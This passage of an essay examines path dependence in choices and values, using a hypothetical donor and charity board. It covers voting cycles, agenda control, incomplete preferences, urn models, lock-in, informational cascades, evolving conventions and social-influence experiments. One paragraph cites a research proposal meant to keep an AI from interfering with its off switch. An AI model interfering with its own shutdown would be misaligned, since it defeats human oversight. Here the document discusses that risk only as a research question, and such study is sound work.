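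The donor would be in his position if she found p and the link plausible but also found it plausible that there is nothing good about adding happy lives. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses the model to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same problem is described differently. It suggests that a new description changes the order in which a person considers the relevant statements, which then changes her answer.

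List found that two orders can lead to opposite answers on a question if and only if one consistent set of the agent's initial dispositions implies "yes" and another implies "no". Order has a milder effect when the dispositions are consistent but the agent hasn't drawn all their implications. For example, someone who accepts p and the link but has no view on q will accept q if it comes last, but if it comes first she will pass over it and the procedure never returns to it.

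### The price of making order irrelevant

A single person can prevent the order of her decisions from fixing the outcome by making her dispositions consistent before she starts. She then has to give up at least one of them, and logic doesn't determine which. If her other values don't determine it either, they are under-defined on this point, and she still needs some way to choose.

Groups have a harder time, because consistent members don't guarantee a consistent majority. List considered methods that apply the same voting rule to every question and look only at the votes on that question. He proved that no such method can make order irrelevant in every case if members may hold any consistent views, everyone's vote counts equally and every question gets an answer. Order won't matter for every board, but no method of this kind can rule it out, so a group that wants a guarantee has to give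 something up:

- **An answer to every question.** On the trustees' three linked questions, a board could demand majorities of more than two-thirds. With nine trustees that means seven votes. At most two people then dissent from each accepted statement, so at least three people accept all of them, and the statements can't contradict one another. But any three trustees can block a decision, and the order can still affect whether the board reaches an answer at all.
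- **Equal votes.** The board could let one trustee decide everything. The fund's views would be as consistent as hers, and nobody else's would count.
- **Freedom to hold any view.** Order stops mattering if the trustees can stand in a line such that, on every question, those who say "yes" are all on one side of those who say "no". The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on everything. Ada, Ben and Cleo can't do this. Each is the lone dissenter on one question and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. The donor could appoint trustees who differ along a single dimension, but she would be excluding some reasonable views.

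The trustees could also stop treating early answers as binding. They would then need to look at all three questions together and decide which majority to overrule. Since every majority here is two to one, the votes give them no reason to overrule one rather than another. Reversing the rule, so that the board revises older verdicts to fit the newest, would only give the last question the advantage. List mentions two practical drawbacks of reopening old decisions, lost credibility and the expense of reversing what a government has already done. A charity whose staff and grantees had relied on its decisions would face both.

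### Agendas and majority cycles

Suppose the trustees set the philosophy aside and vote on whether to prevent extinction, run clinics or save the money for later. Ada ranks the options in that order. Ben prefers clinics, then saving, then prevention. Cleo prefers saving, then prevention, then clinics.

A majority prefers prevention to clinics (Ada and Cleo), clinics to saving (Ada and Ben), and saving to prevention (Ben and Cleo). Each trustee has a complete and consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle.

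If the chair puts two options to a vote and then matches the winner against the third, the option introduced last always wins. If saving comes last, prevention beats clinics and then loses to saving. If prevention comes last, clinics beat saving and then lose to prevention. If clinics come last, saving beats prevention and then loses to clinics.

When the trustees look ahead, the result changes but still depends on the order of the votes. Suppose saving comes last and the trustees know one another's rankings. Ada sees that if prevention wins the first vote, it will lose the second to saving, which she likes least. She therefore votes for clinics, which then beat saving. If all the trustees reason like this, the winner is the option that beats the one introduced last, so the chair can still get any result by choosing the right order.

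Aki Lehtinen, of the University of Helsinki, notes that the order of votes doesn't matter when one option would beat every other in a direct vote, provided people vote sincerely, or strategically with complete information. But he adds that cycles are not the only source of path-dependence in voting.

Cycles are much harder to avoid when people vote on several quantities at once. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered voters who each have an ideal point in a space of two or more dimensions and prefer proposals closer to it. Either there is a proposal that no majority would replace, or a series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other. The first case requires an unusually symmetrical arrangement of ideal points.

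For the trustees, let a proposal be a pair of numbers: the millions of dollars to spend on prevention and on clinics, with the rest going into savings. Ada's ideal is (40, 20), Ben's is (30, 40) and Cleo's is (20, 20). The board starts at a reasonable compromise, (30, 25), and the chair makes three proposals in turn. Here is how far each one is from each trustee's ideal:

| Proposal | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Who votes for it |
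|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 25) | 11.2 | 15.0 | 11.2 | (starting point) |
| (19, 30) | 23.3 | 14.9 | 10.0 | Ben and Cleo |
| (44, 42) | 22.4 | 14.1 | 32.6 | Ada and Ben |
| (42, 0) | 20.1 | 41.8 | 29.7 | Ada and Cleo |

The fund now spends nothing on clinics, although every trustee wanted to spend at least $20 million on them. All three would have preferred the compromise they started from.

McKelvey (1979) showed in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that majority votes can generally connect almost any two points, even when preferences aren't measured by distance. His much weaker assumptions are that people's preferences vary continuously, so that tiny changes in a proposal never cause sudden jumps in how much they like it, and that no two people have the same preferences in any small region. McKelvey pointed out that a suitable agenda can then reach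 even outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative.

The theorems show that such an agenda exists, but not that a real chair could use it. The chair must know what everyone wants, and the voters must judge each proposal without considering what comes next. Ben supported the first change because it brought the outcome slightly closer to his ideal, from a distance of 15.0 to 14.9, and he might not have supported it if he had suspected where it would lead. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that moving a vote towards the centre of the voters' ideals is much easier than moving it away. They expect plausible agendas to end in the central area.

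The chair in the example also has to be able to stop the voting, because otherwise any trustee could propose (30, 25) again and win unanimously. Always allowing one more vote protects the trustees from a manipulative chair, but the board may then never settle on a budget. Unless a proposal lies on the straight line between two trustees' ideals, both of them would prefer some point on that line. No proposal lies on all three of the lines joining Ada's, Ben's and Cleo's ideals, so there is always a pair who want to change it.

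Institutions can supply the stability. Kenneth Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) examines voting on one dimension at a time. If the trustees vote separately on each budget line, the middle trustee's figure wins each time, so they choose $30 million for prevention and $20 million for clinics whichever line they take first. But Ben and Cleo would both prefer (27, 22), and they cannot propose it as a package under this rule. The order would matter again if the amount a trustee wanted to spend on clinics depended on how much was going to prevention. Whoever decides how to divide the budget into lines also gains some of the power that the chair has lost.

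### Two values with no exchange rate

The order of decisions can matter even without a committee or a cycle. Suppose the donor is alive and decides for herself. She cares about preventing extinction and running clinics, but has no view on how much of one is worth how much of the other. We can describe her position with two numbers, the first for progress on prevention and the second for progress on clinics. She accepts a change only if it raises at least one number and lowers neither.

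She starts at (0, 0), and two potential partners offer her projects worth (3, 1) and (1, 3). She accepts whichever offer she hears first and turns down the other. For example, if she has accepted (3, 1), she turns down (1, 3) because it would reduce her progress on prevention.

She is not indifferent between the projects. If she thought they were equally valuable, any small improvement to one would make her prefer it. But if she holds (3, 1) and someone raises the other offer to (1.5, 3.5), she still refuses. Early luck can also affect which later offers she accepts. If a third partner offers (2, 4), she accepts if she holds (1, 3) and refuses if she holds (3, 1).

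*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a similar idea from economics, Truman Bewley's "inertia condition", under which a person with incomplete preferences leaves a default option only for something she definitely prefers. In the donor's rule, the default is whatever she currently holds.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI agents, proposed treating an agent like this as a committee. One member of the donor's committee cares only about prevention and the other only about clinics, and each can veto any change. He argued that any agent that has incomplete preferences and that nobody can exploit behaves like such a committee, or like a market whose traders accept only deals that suit them. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, which depends on earlier trades. Two markets with the same goods and prices may therefore respond differently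 to the same offer.

Many decision theorists doubt that a rational agent could have preferences like these. They often rely on money-pump arguments. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone could charge her a little for each swap until she was back where she started, with less money. The donor is safe from this because she never accepts a change that makes either number worse. Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) holds that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments rely on substantive assumptions that may be false.

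But the donor can still miss an option that is better for both prevention and clinics. Suppose she holds (1, 3) and can reach (2, 4) only by first swapping to (3, 1). She refuses that swap because clinics would suffer, so she stays at (1, 3). She would also have refused the second swap, from (3, 1) to (2, 4), because prevention would suffer.

### Whether planning ahead removes the effect

The most direct remedy is for the donor to choose an exchange rate. If she values a unit of prevention and a unit of clinics equally, (2, 4) scores 6 and the other two projects score 4 each. This gives her a complete ranking, so order won't matter as long as the options stay open. But she started with no view on the exchange rate, and a different rate could put (3, 1) on top. The same friends and books that would have influenced her choice of project may influence her choice of rate.

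Wentworth later changed his mind about committees. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the members would do better to sign a contract before any offers arrive. Their example is two friends ordering pizza, but the argument also applies to the donor. The clinics member promises not to veto a move from (1, 3) to (3, 1), and the prevention member promises not to veto a move from (3, 1) to (2, 4).

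The contract may be unfair if one kind of offer comes up more often than the other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let a lottery decide which promises take effect. With the right probabilities, the committee ends up at (3, 1) exactly as often as before, but it reaches (2, 4) more often and gets stuck at (1, 3) less often, which both members prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent able to make commitments has a reason to keep filling such gaps in its preferences until it acts as if it were maximising a single scale of value.

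If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the order of offers matters less after the contract, but the contract itself may be path-dependent. The members could agree on many rankings, some better for prevention and others better for clinics, and Wentworth and Lorell don't establish which one the members would choose. The members gain nothing from a contract when the only projects on offer are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Wentworth and Lorell treat that case as a tie, so the first offer can still decide it. The weak points they list include that the members look ahead when they sign but not when they trade, and that the members may not agree on terms if they expect different offers.

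Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can avoid bad outcomes without completing its preferences. Under his rule, the agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps, rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely from the rest. If the donor knows that all three projects are available, she rules out (1, 3), because (2, 4) is better on both counts, and can choose either (2, 4) or (3, 1). She may have to make a swap that looks bad on its own, but she knows which project it will lead to.

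Wentworth objected in the comments that Petersen had only moved the problem to the start. Once the donor has picked a plan, she behaves as if she had always preferred its destination. Petersen answered that this confuses what she chose with what she was willing to choose. He compared her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but it could just as well have gone the other way, and might next time.

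The disagreement mattered to them because of Thornley's AI safety proposal that a system with no preference between being shut down sooner or later would have no reason to interfere with its off switch. Wentworth cares about what such a system would do after making its plan, while Petersen's theorems concern which plans it would find acceptable. On either account, a plan can stop the order of foreseeable offers from trapping the donor in an inferior position, but her values still don't tell her whether to aim for (2, 4) or (3, 1).

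A person could choose the best plan at the outset and stick to it even when a later step looks unattractive. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets it as cooperation between a person's successive selves. The usual shortcut for complicated decisions is to solve the last choice first and work backwards. Jaffray notes that this is unreliable for people who depart from standard expected utility theory, so finding a good plan can take far more computation. He proposes methods that keep the task manageable.

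The donor's plan cannot cover offers she never imagined, so her history can matter even under Petersen's rule. Suppose she turned down (3, 1) for (1, 3) and is then unexpectedly offered (2, 0). She has no preference between (2, 0) and what she holds, but an extended version of the rule forbids her to take anything worse than an option she knowingly passed up, so she must refuse. A donor who had never heard of (3, 1) could accept. Petersen proves a limit to this effect. If the options fall into separate groups, where each option is comparable to every other in its group but to none outside it, the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. A fund meant to last for centuries would receive many offers its founder could not have foreseen, so it would have to rely more on that guarantee than on her original plan.

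## Models of social influence: when early chance persists and when it fades

The donor and the trustees kept their underlying views in all of those models, and only the order of their decisions mattered. But people also form views by watching one another. If newcomers to a group follow those who came before them, a few chance events at the start could set the group's direction for good, or the effect could fade as more people arrive. Mathematicians and economists have built models that produce each result.

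### Copying one person at random

A hypothetical city has two donors, one who funds efforts to prevent extinction and one who funds rural clinics. Newcomers arrive one at a time. Each has lunch with an existing donor chosen at random and adopts that donor's cause for life.

This is the Pólya urn, which Page used to show that chance can matter even when order doesn't. Red balls stand for donors to prevention and black balls for donors to clinics. The urn starts with one of each, and every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour.

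The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The probability of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blacks in a row are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to have gained zero, one or two red balls.

Every possible number of reds remains equally likely however long the process runs. Any particular sequence of n draws that includes k reds has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences. The probability of drawing k reds is the product of the two, which is 1/(n+1) whatever k is. After 1,000 newcomers, the city is as likely to have gained 3 prevention donors as 500 or 997.

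*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the standard theorem that the share of red balls approaches a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The share settles because each new ball joins a larger urn and so changes the share by less. The thousandth draw moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The share can settle anywhere because it has no tendency to rise or fall. If 70% of donors fund prevention, the next newcomer has a 70% chance of joining them, so the expected share stays at 70%.

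The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) remarks that the first few draws more or less determine the long-run share. If the first newcomer chooses prevention, it has a 75% chance of being the majority cause in the long run. If eight of the first ten do, the chance is 97%. Nothing offsets early luck in this city, because nobody ever leaves, changes her mind or considers the merits of either cause.

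### Causes that improve as people join

The economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models newcomers who have preferences of their own. His model concerns technologies that get better as more people use them, but it also fits the donors. Suppose half of the newcomers lean towards prevention and half towards clinics, and they arrive in random order. Each cause becomes more rewarding to fund as more donors join it, because its donors share staff, data and experience.

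Suppose each newcomer gives her own leaning as much weight as four extra colleagues donating to a cause, so she follows it unless the other cause is at least five donors ahead. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to shift the gap between the causes by one donor in either direction. Once one cause leads by five, every later newcomer joins it whatever her leaning, so its lead keeps growing. On average, it takes 25 newcomers for one cause to reach that lead. The two causes start with equal chances, but one that gets three donors ahead has an 80% chance of taking over.

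A cause with more sympathisers is more likely to win, but it can still lose. If 60% of newcomers leaned towards prevention, clinics would still take over about 12% of the time, according to the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical note that treats the model as a random walk.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents an earlier version of the model and sets out the consequences of this. An observer who knew everyone's preferences, but not the order of arrival, couldn't predict the winner. The result also becomes hard to reverse. When prevention is five ahead, a subsidy worth slightly more than one colleague would persuade the next clinics-leaning donor to choose clinics. After another hundred arrivals, it would have to be worth more than 101 colleagues.

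The winning option may also be worse for everyone, even without bad luck. Suppose all donors agree that funding prevention is worth 10 to the first donor and that this value rises by 1 each time someone funds it, while clinics start at 9 and rise by 3 each time someone funds them. The first donor picks prevention, and so does everyone after her, since clinics stay at 9 until someone funds them. The third donor gets 12, but would have got 15 from clinics if the first two had chosen them.

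Lock-in depends on popularity making a cause more attractive. Some donors instead prefer neglected causes, because they think each extra dollar achieves less in a crowded field. In Arthur's model, these diminishing returns push the two causes towards equal shares, whatever order donors arrive in. The causes can also coexist if the benefits of popularity level off.

Economists still dispute Arthur's best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, but the mathematics doesn't depend on it. A more serious limit for our purposes is that people's behaviour in the model gets locked in while their preferences stay the same. A donor who prefers clinics but joins the majority in funding prevention would go back to clinics if the benefits of working with the majority disappeared, unless years of prevention work had changed her values.

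### Taking other people's choices as evidence

People may also follow a crowd because they think it knows something. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can lead a group of rational people to the wrong choice. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for a person to copy those before her, whatever her own information suggests. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of "herd behaviour" in the same year.

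Suppose a new charity is equally likely to be excellent or useless, and donors decide in turn whether to fund it. Each wants to fund it if it is more likely than not to be excellent. Before deciding, each donor makes a private inquiry that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Donors can see what earlier donors decided but not what they found.

The first donor follows her own inquiry. The second knows what the first must have found. If his own result agrees, he makes the same decision, and if it doesn't, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. When the charity is in fact excellent, the first two decisions have these probabilities:

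| First two decisions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both fund it | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) | 0.595 |
| Both decline | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) | 0.195 |
| One funds it, one declines | (0.7 × 0.3 × ½) + (0.3 × 0.7 × ½) | 0.210 |

If the first two donors both fund the charity, the third will fund it even if her own finding was unfavourable. Her finding cancels out the first donor's, and the second donor is more likely to have funded it because of a favourable finding than because of a coin toss after an unfavourable one. She therefore puts the chance that the charity is excellent at 57%. Since she would have funded it whatever she found, the fourth donor learns nothing from her decision. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was, so they all fund it too. If the first two both decline, everyone after them declines for the same reason.

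When the first two disagree, their results cancel out and the third donor starts afresh, so we can ignore those cases and compare the other two. The chance that the group ends up rejecting an excellent charity is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 24.7%, and the chance that it ends up funding the charity is 75.3%. For a useless charity, the two probabilities are swapped. Cascades also start quickly, with only about a 1 in 2,400 chance (0.21⁵) that none has begun after ten donors.

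A donor who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so the crowd's experience hardly helps her. Eleven donors who shared their results and went with the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Donors in a cascade miss this benefit because their choices stop revealing their own results.

A slightly better-informed leader can make the group wrong more often. Suppose the first donor's inquiries are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second donor now defers to her instead of tossing a coin, and so do all the others, so the whole group is wrong whenever she is, which is 29% of the time.

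### Why cascades break

A cascade can involve a million people and still contain only the information of the first two, so weak new evidence can end it. Suppose an auditor publishes an unfavourable report on the charity, using a method that is right 65% of the time, which makes it less reliable than any one donor's private inquiry. A donor whose own inquiry was also unfavourable now puts the chance that the charity is excellent at 41%, so she declines. The cascade ends because donors are acting on their own results again.

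Repeated public information can also lead a group to the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public information, the group is in the correct cascade 81% of the time by the thousandth person. One public signal per thousand people, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. If independent public signals keep arriving, people eventually settle on the correct choice.

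Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real case among 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. A new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the hybrid corn tasted worse.

When people punish dissenters, benefit from doing what others do or simply like to conform, each new follower makes the pattern harder to break, unlike in a cascade, where later followers add nothing. In Arthur's model, even the hundredth follower adds to the lead. These kinds of conformity may look identical from outside, so we can't tell how long a shared view will last without knowing why people hold it.

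### When the question is one of values

In the charity example, a cascade is "wrong" if people reject an excellent charity or fund a useless one. This assumes that the question has a correct answer, that the answer is the same for everyone, and that people's private signals track it better than chance. These assumptions may not hold for the question of whether adding happy lives is good.

A moral realist could keep the model and treat moral intuitions as the private signals. But nobody knows how accurate those intuitions are, and people raised in the same culture don't form them independently. If we judge by idealised values instead, a cascade is wrong for a donor when it leads her to a view she would reject after ideal reflection. The same cascade could then be wrong for her and right for her neighbour.

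If the donor's values are under-defined, there is no right answer for her to get wrong, but she could still be mistaken about how the crowd reached its view. Suppose she adopts a view because 500 thoughtful people hold it, and she assumes that each of them worked it out separately, when in fact two did and the other 498 followed. If she would drop the view on learning this, she has a reason to object to how she came to hold it, even if no rival view is any truer. The donors in the formal model can't make this mistake, because they all understand how cascades work.

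The reassuring result about public information is also weaker for values, because it relies on a stream of independent evidence about a fixed truth. No trial can show whether extra happy lives are good in the way that one can show that a clinic fails to reduce deaths. New arguments about values do appear, and some may persuade almost everyone who hears them, but others may persuade only people whose history has made them receptive. Even the corn growers' change of mind depended partly on values, since they had to weigh taste against yield.

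### Conventions that errors eventually dislodge

Peyton Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied what happens when people occasionally make mistakes, which nobody in Arthur's model does after one cause has taken over. In Young's model, people meet repeatedly to play a coordination game, in which each does best by following the same convention as the other. Each player looks at an incomplete sample of what others did in the past and usually chooses the best reply to it, but sometimes does something else by mistake.

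Without mistakes, the group can settle into one convention for good, and early play can determine which. Rasmus Bokrantz explains in an essay on the model that the group can't settle permanently if mistakes continue, because a run of errors will eventually be long enough to tip it into another convention. Young proved that when errors are very rare, the group typically spends almost all of its time in one particular convention, regardless of where it started. He called this convention stochastically stable.

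Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached a similar result for a finite population in which strategies spread according to their success. They stressed that the random changes must be possible in every period; a single disturbance wouldn't have the same effect.

A simplified example shows how the starting point loses its influence. Seven trustees each propose a project every year. Clinic projects work only if at least five trustees back them, while prevention projects need three. Each trustee therefore proposes a clinic project if at least five trustees did so last year, and a prevention project otherwise. Each also has a 1% chance of doing the opposite by mistake.

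A board that funds prevention switches to clinics only if at least five trustees make a mistake in the same year, which happens about once in 480 million years. A board that funds clinics switches to prevention if at least three make one in the same year, which happens about once in 29,000 years. In the very long run, the board funds prevention more than 99.99% of the time, even if its founder chose clinics.

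But the stable convention need not be the better one. Prevention wins here because it is harder to dislodge, and it would win even if all seven trustees preferred a board that funded clinics. A group's starting point can stop affecting where it ends up without the group getting any closer to the truth or to what its members want.

The wait can also be so long that the starting point matters in practice. Suppose a custom gives way only if five particular people abandon it by mistake in the same period, and each does so independently with probability 0.01. The chance of this in any one period is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, so the average wait is 10 billion periods. That is about twice the age of the Earth if the five meet once a year, and about 27 million years if they meet every day.

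These figures are very sensitive to the assumptions. If each person's chance of a mistake were 0.1, the average wait would fall to 100,000 periods. At the original error rate, the wait would be about 500 periods if the five could change one at a time, with each change sticking until the next. The errors also may not be independent. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance per period of a war or scandal that made all five reconsider at once, the custom would end after about 1,000 periods on average.

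Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, applied this approach to social norms, which he described as patterns that everyone follows, expects others to follow, and wants to follow as long as others do. This description fits some moral norms better than others. A person who keeps promises partly because everyone else does might stop if others stopped, whereas a convinced vegetarian in a meat-eating town already avoids meat even though most people around her eat it.

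### Disturbances against reinforcement

A small change to the Pólya urn reverses its long-run result. Suppose that instead of a newcomer having lunch with a randomly chosen donor, that donor brings in ten recruits each time, nine for her own cause and one for the other. If 90% of donors fund prevention, the expected share of prevention supporters among the next recruits is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, which is less than 90%, so the majority tends to shrink. The same happens to any majority, and the city ends up evenly divided.

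This model is called Friedman's urn, after Bernard Friedman. Pemantle notes that many people are surprised that the result holds even with 1,000 recruits to the donor's own cause and one to the other. Continuing disturbances of any size remove the effect of the early draws, because nothing in the basic Pólya urn counteracts them.

The imbalance can fade very slowly. Let α be the number of recruits to the donor's own cause and β the number to the other. If α is more than three times β, the imbalance after n draws shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power −2β/(α+β). With nine recruits against one, the number of draws must grow 32-fold for the remaining imbalance to halve. With 1,000 against one, it must grow by a factor that has 151 digits. No real group will recruit that many people, so in practice the effects of its early history would last.

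Stronger reinforcement can fully withstand continuing disturbances. Suppose each newcomer asks three randomly chosen donors, with repeats allowed, and joins the majority of the three. If 60% of the city funds prevention, a newcomer will fund it with probability 64.8%, so majorities tend to grow. Pemantle shows that one cause's share approaches 100%.

Suppose each newcomer does the opposite of what the majority advises with some fixed probability. The theorems that Pemantle sets out imply that if this probability is below one in six, one cause ends up with a lasting majority, and early luck helps decide which. At one in twenty, for example, the city settles at a split of about 94% to 6%. If the probability is above one in six, such as one in five, the city always ends up evenly divided.

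So errors that continue forever don't always erase the past. They do in Young's model because his players draw on a limited stretch of past play, so a long enough run of errors can always overturn a convention. The city's newcomers, however, consult everyone who has ever joined, so after 10,000 arrivals, five errors in a row change the shares by only about a twentieth of a percentage point. The Ergodic Theorem gives conditions under which a process's starting point stops affecting its long-run behavior. It applies to the seven trustees but not to the city, because the city's number of possible states keeps growing.

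Whether early chance persists therefore depends on whether disturbances continue and how large they are compared with the reinforcement built up by then. It also depends on how much weight people give to the past. Acemoglu and Jackson (2015) modelled people who each interact with the generation before them and the one after in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*. They found that in a sufficiently backward-looking society, history alone determines whether the norm is high or low cooperation.

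Real groups have features of both kinds of model. Members die and newcomers replace them, which limits the group's memory. But their books and charters stay in circulation, and newcomers may give these as much weight as they give living members. We can't learn from the models how strongly real people follow one another or how often they break away, but researchers can estimate both by starting several similar groups separately and watching whether they diverge.

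## Experiments on social influence and order effects

Nobody can rerun a city's history to see whether its donors would have settled on a different cause, but experimenters can approximate this. They randomly divide people into separate groups, offer every group the same options, and show each person only the choices of earlier people in their own group. If the groups diverge by more than chance would explain, early choices within each group must have made a difference. Other experiments leave out social influence and change the order in which people consider the same moral dilemmas, or in which a committee votes.

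### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a music website and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the others into eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

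The team ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. The second time, they appeared in a list with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

In both experiments, popular songs did better and unpopular songs did worse in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger with the ranked list. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent visitors. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

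A later run with 2,930 people, whose backgrounds and tastes differed from those of the original visitors, gave similar results. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertisers and critics. Their visitors took part only once and couldn't discuss the songs. But downloading a free song required no commitment, and visitors who followed the crowd could forget the song the next day.

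### Political opinions that change sides

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) used the same design to study political and cultural opinions, which are closer to values. The researchers recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans online and assigned 2,271 people to ten worlds. Each person agreed or disagreed with 20 statements on issues that might become controversial in future, such as robot lawyers, obedience and group loyalty. The researchers chose statements on which the parties did not yet differ much.

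In eight of the worlds, the colour of the statement showed which party had been more likely to agree with it so far: blue for Democrats, red for Republicans and purple for a tie. In the other two worlds, the statement was always purple.

The colours widened the average gap between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who agreed. Among people with strong party loyalties, the gap was about 10 points without the colours and 29 with them. Among people with weaker loyalties, it was 8 points without them and 21 with them.

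Which party took which side was largely down to chance. In one world, Democrats backed a statement about student character and Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the parties took the opposite positions. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans in at least one world and less favourable in at least one other. For any two worlds with the colours, the chance that the parties had swapped sides on an issue was 49%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

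The first ten people to respond had a large influence. The gap between the parties among those ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the worlds without colours, which reflects the parties' existing leanings, had a correlation of only 0.18 with the gap in the worlds with them. (Another passage of the paper gives this second figure as 0.43, which is still well below 0.67.)

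Opinions also grouped together by accident. In two of the worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think that life would be better in 100 years, and in a third they were more likely to think so. On average, the way opinions went together in one world explained only 3% of the variation in another. Someone who grew up in one of these worlds might look for a deep principle connecting her party's views when there was none.

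A second experiment, with 2,310 people, turned the survey into a game. Players could win $100 by predicting which party would favour a statement, but first they had to choose an explanation for their party's position. The researchers expected the prize to strengthen social influence, but influence weakened instead. In the worlds with colours, 38% of predictions went against the trend so far, perhaps because explaining a position made players think about the statement itself. Early luck still had an effect, but existing leanings now predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten players did (0.42).

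These experiments show that chance can decide which party adopts a new position, but they are weaker evidence that chance changes what people value. Participants were asked for their own opinion "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", so some may have been expressing party loyalty instead of conviction. Macy and colleagues also do not claim that luck explains older disputes, such as the one over reproductive rights, where they accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinion.

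### Crowds that correct themselves

A crowd's early choice may not last even if newcomers follow the crowd to some extent. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) set out the condition for it to last: at some point, the share of newcomers who choose the option must at least equal the share of earlier people who chose it.

Suppose 15% of donors would choose clinics if they knew nothing about other donors, but by chance 95% of the first arrivals choose them. Each later donor gives equal weight to her own inclination and to the crowd, so 55% of the next wave choose clinics, halfway between 15% and 95%. If that wave is as large as the first, the overall share falls to 75%, and 45% of the wave after that choose clinics. The share keeps falling towards 15%, so the effect of the early luck fades even though the crowd strongly influences every later donor.

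Van de Rijt found the same pattern when he went back to earlier experiments. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another line, after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. A group in which 37% copy a unanimous error can't keep the error going, although psychologists often cite Asch's result as proof of the power of conformity.

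He also reanalysed a laboratory test of informational cascades, in which participants guessed which of two urns a coloured ball had come from. The theory predicts that after enough matching guesses, everyone will ignore their own ball and copy the earlier guesses. But when about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next guesses were wrong, and when 64% were wrong, 57% were. People gave their own evidence more weight than the theory predicts, which stopped errors from perpetuating themselves.

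The music worlds were also converging. Van de Rijt compared the ranking of songs in each world with the ranking among independent visitors, separately for the first and second halves of the downloads. With the random grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the roughly 0.79 expected if people had chosen by quality alone. With the ranked list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75, and in one of the eight worlds it fell. The correction was therefore nearly complete where social influence was weak and less so where it was stronger. Download counts may even have helped by directing later visitors to good songs, since nobody could try all 48.

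In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity rankings partway through a music-download experiment, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. This weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. But wherever the inversion had put a worse song ahead of a better one, the better song then gained on the worse one.

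Van de Rijt then ran his own experiment, which was long enough for the process to finish. He gave 5,068 people seven choices between two options, including wallpapers, fictional election candidates and ideas for helping the environment. He displayed false counts that gave the less popular option about 93% of the earlier votes. By the end, the other option had won a majority in all seven cases.

Two of the seven came out differently when participants could choose only between the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both predecessors had picked the same option, the computer picked it for the participant too. Under these rules, the less popular election candidate and environmental idea stayed ahead because many participants never got the chance to choose the alternative, not because people had become more conformist. The donor's friends may influence her in the same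 way if they are the reason she never hears a good case for clinics.

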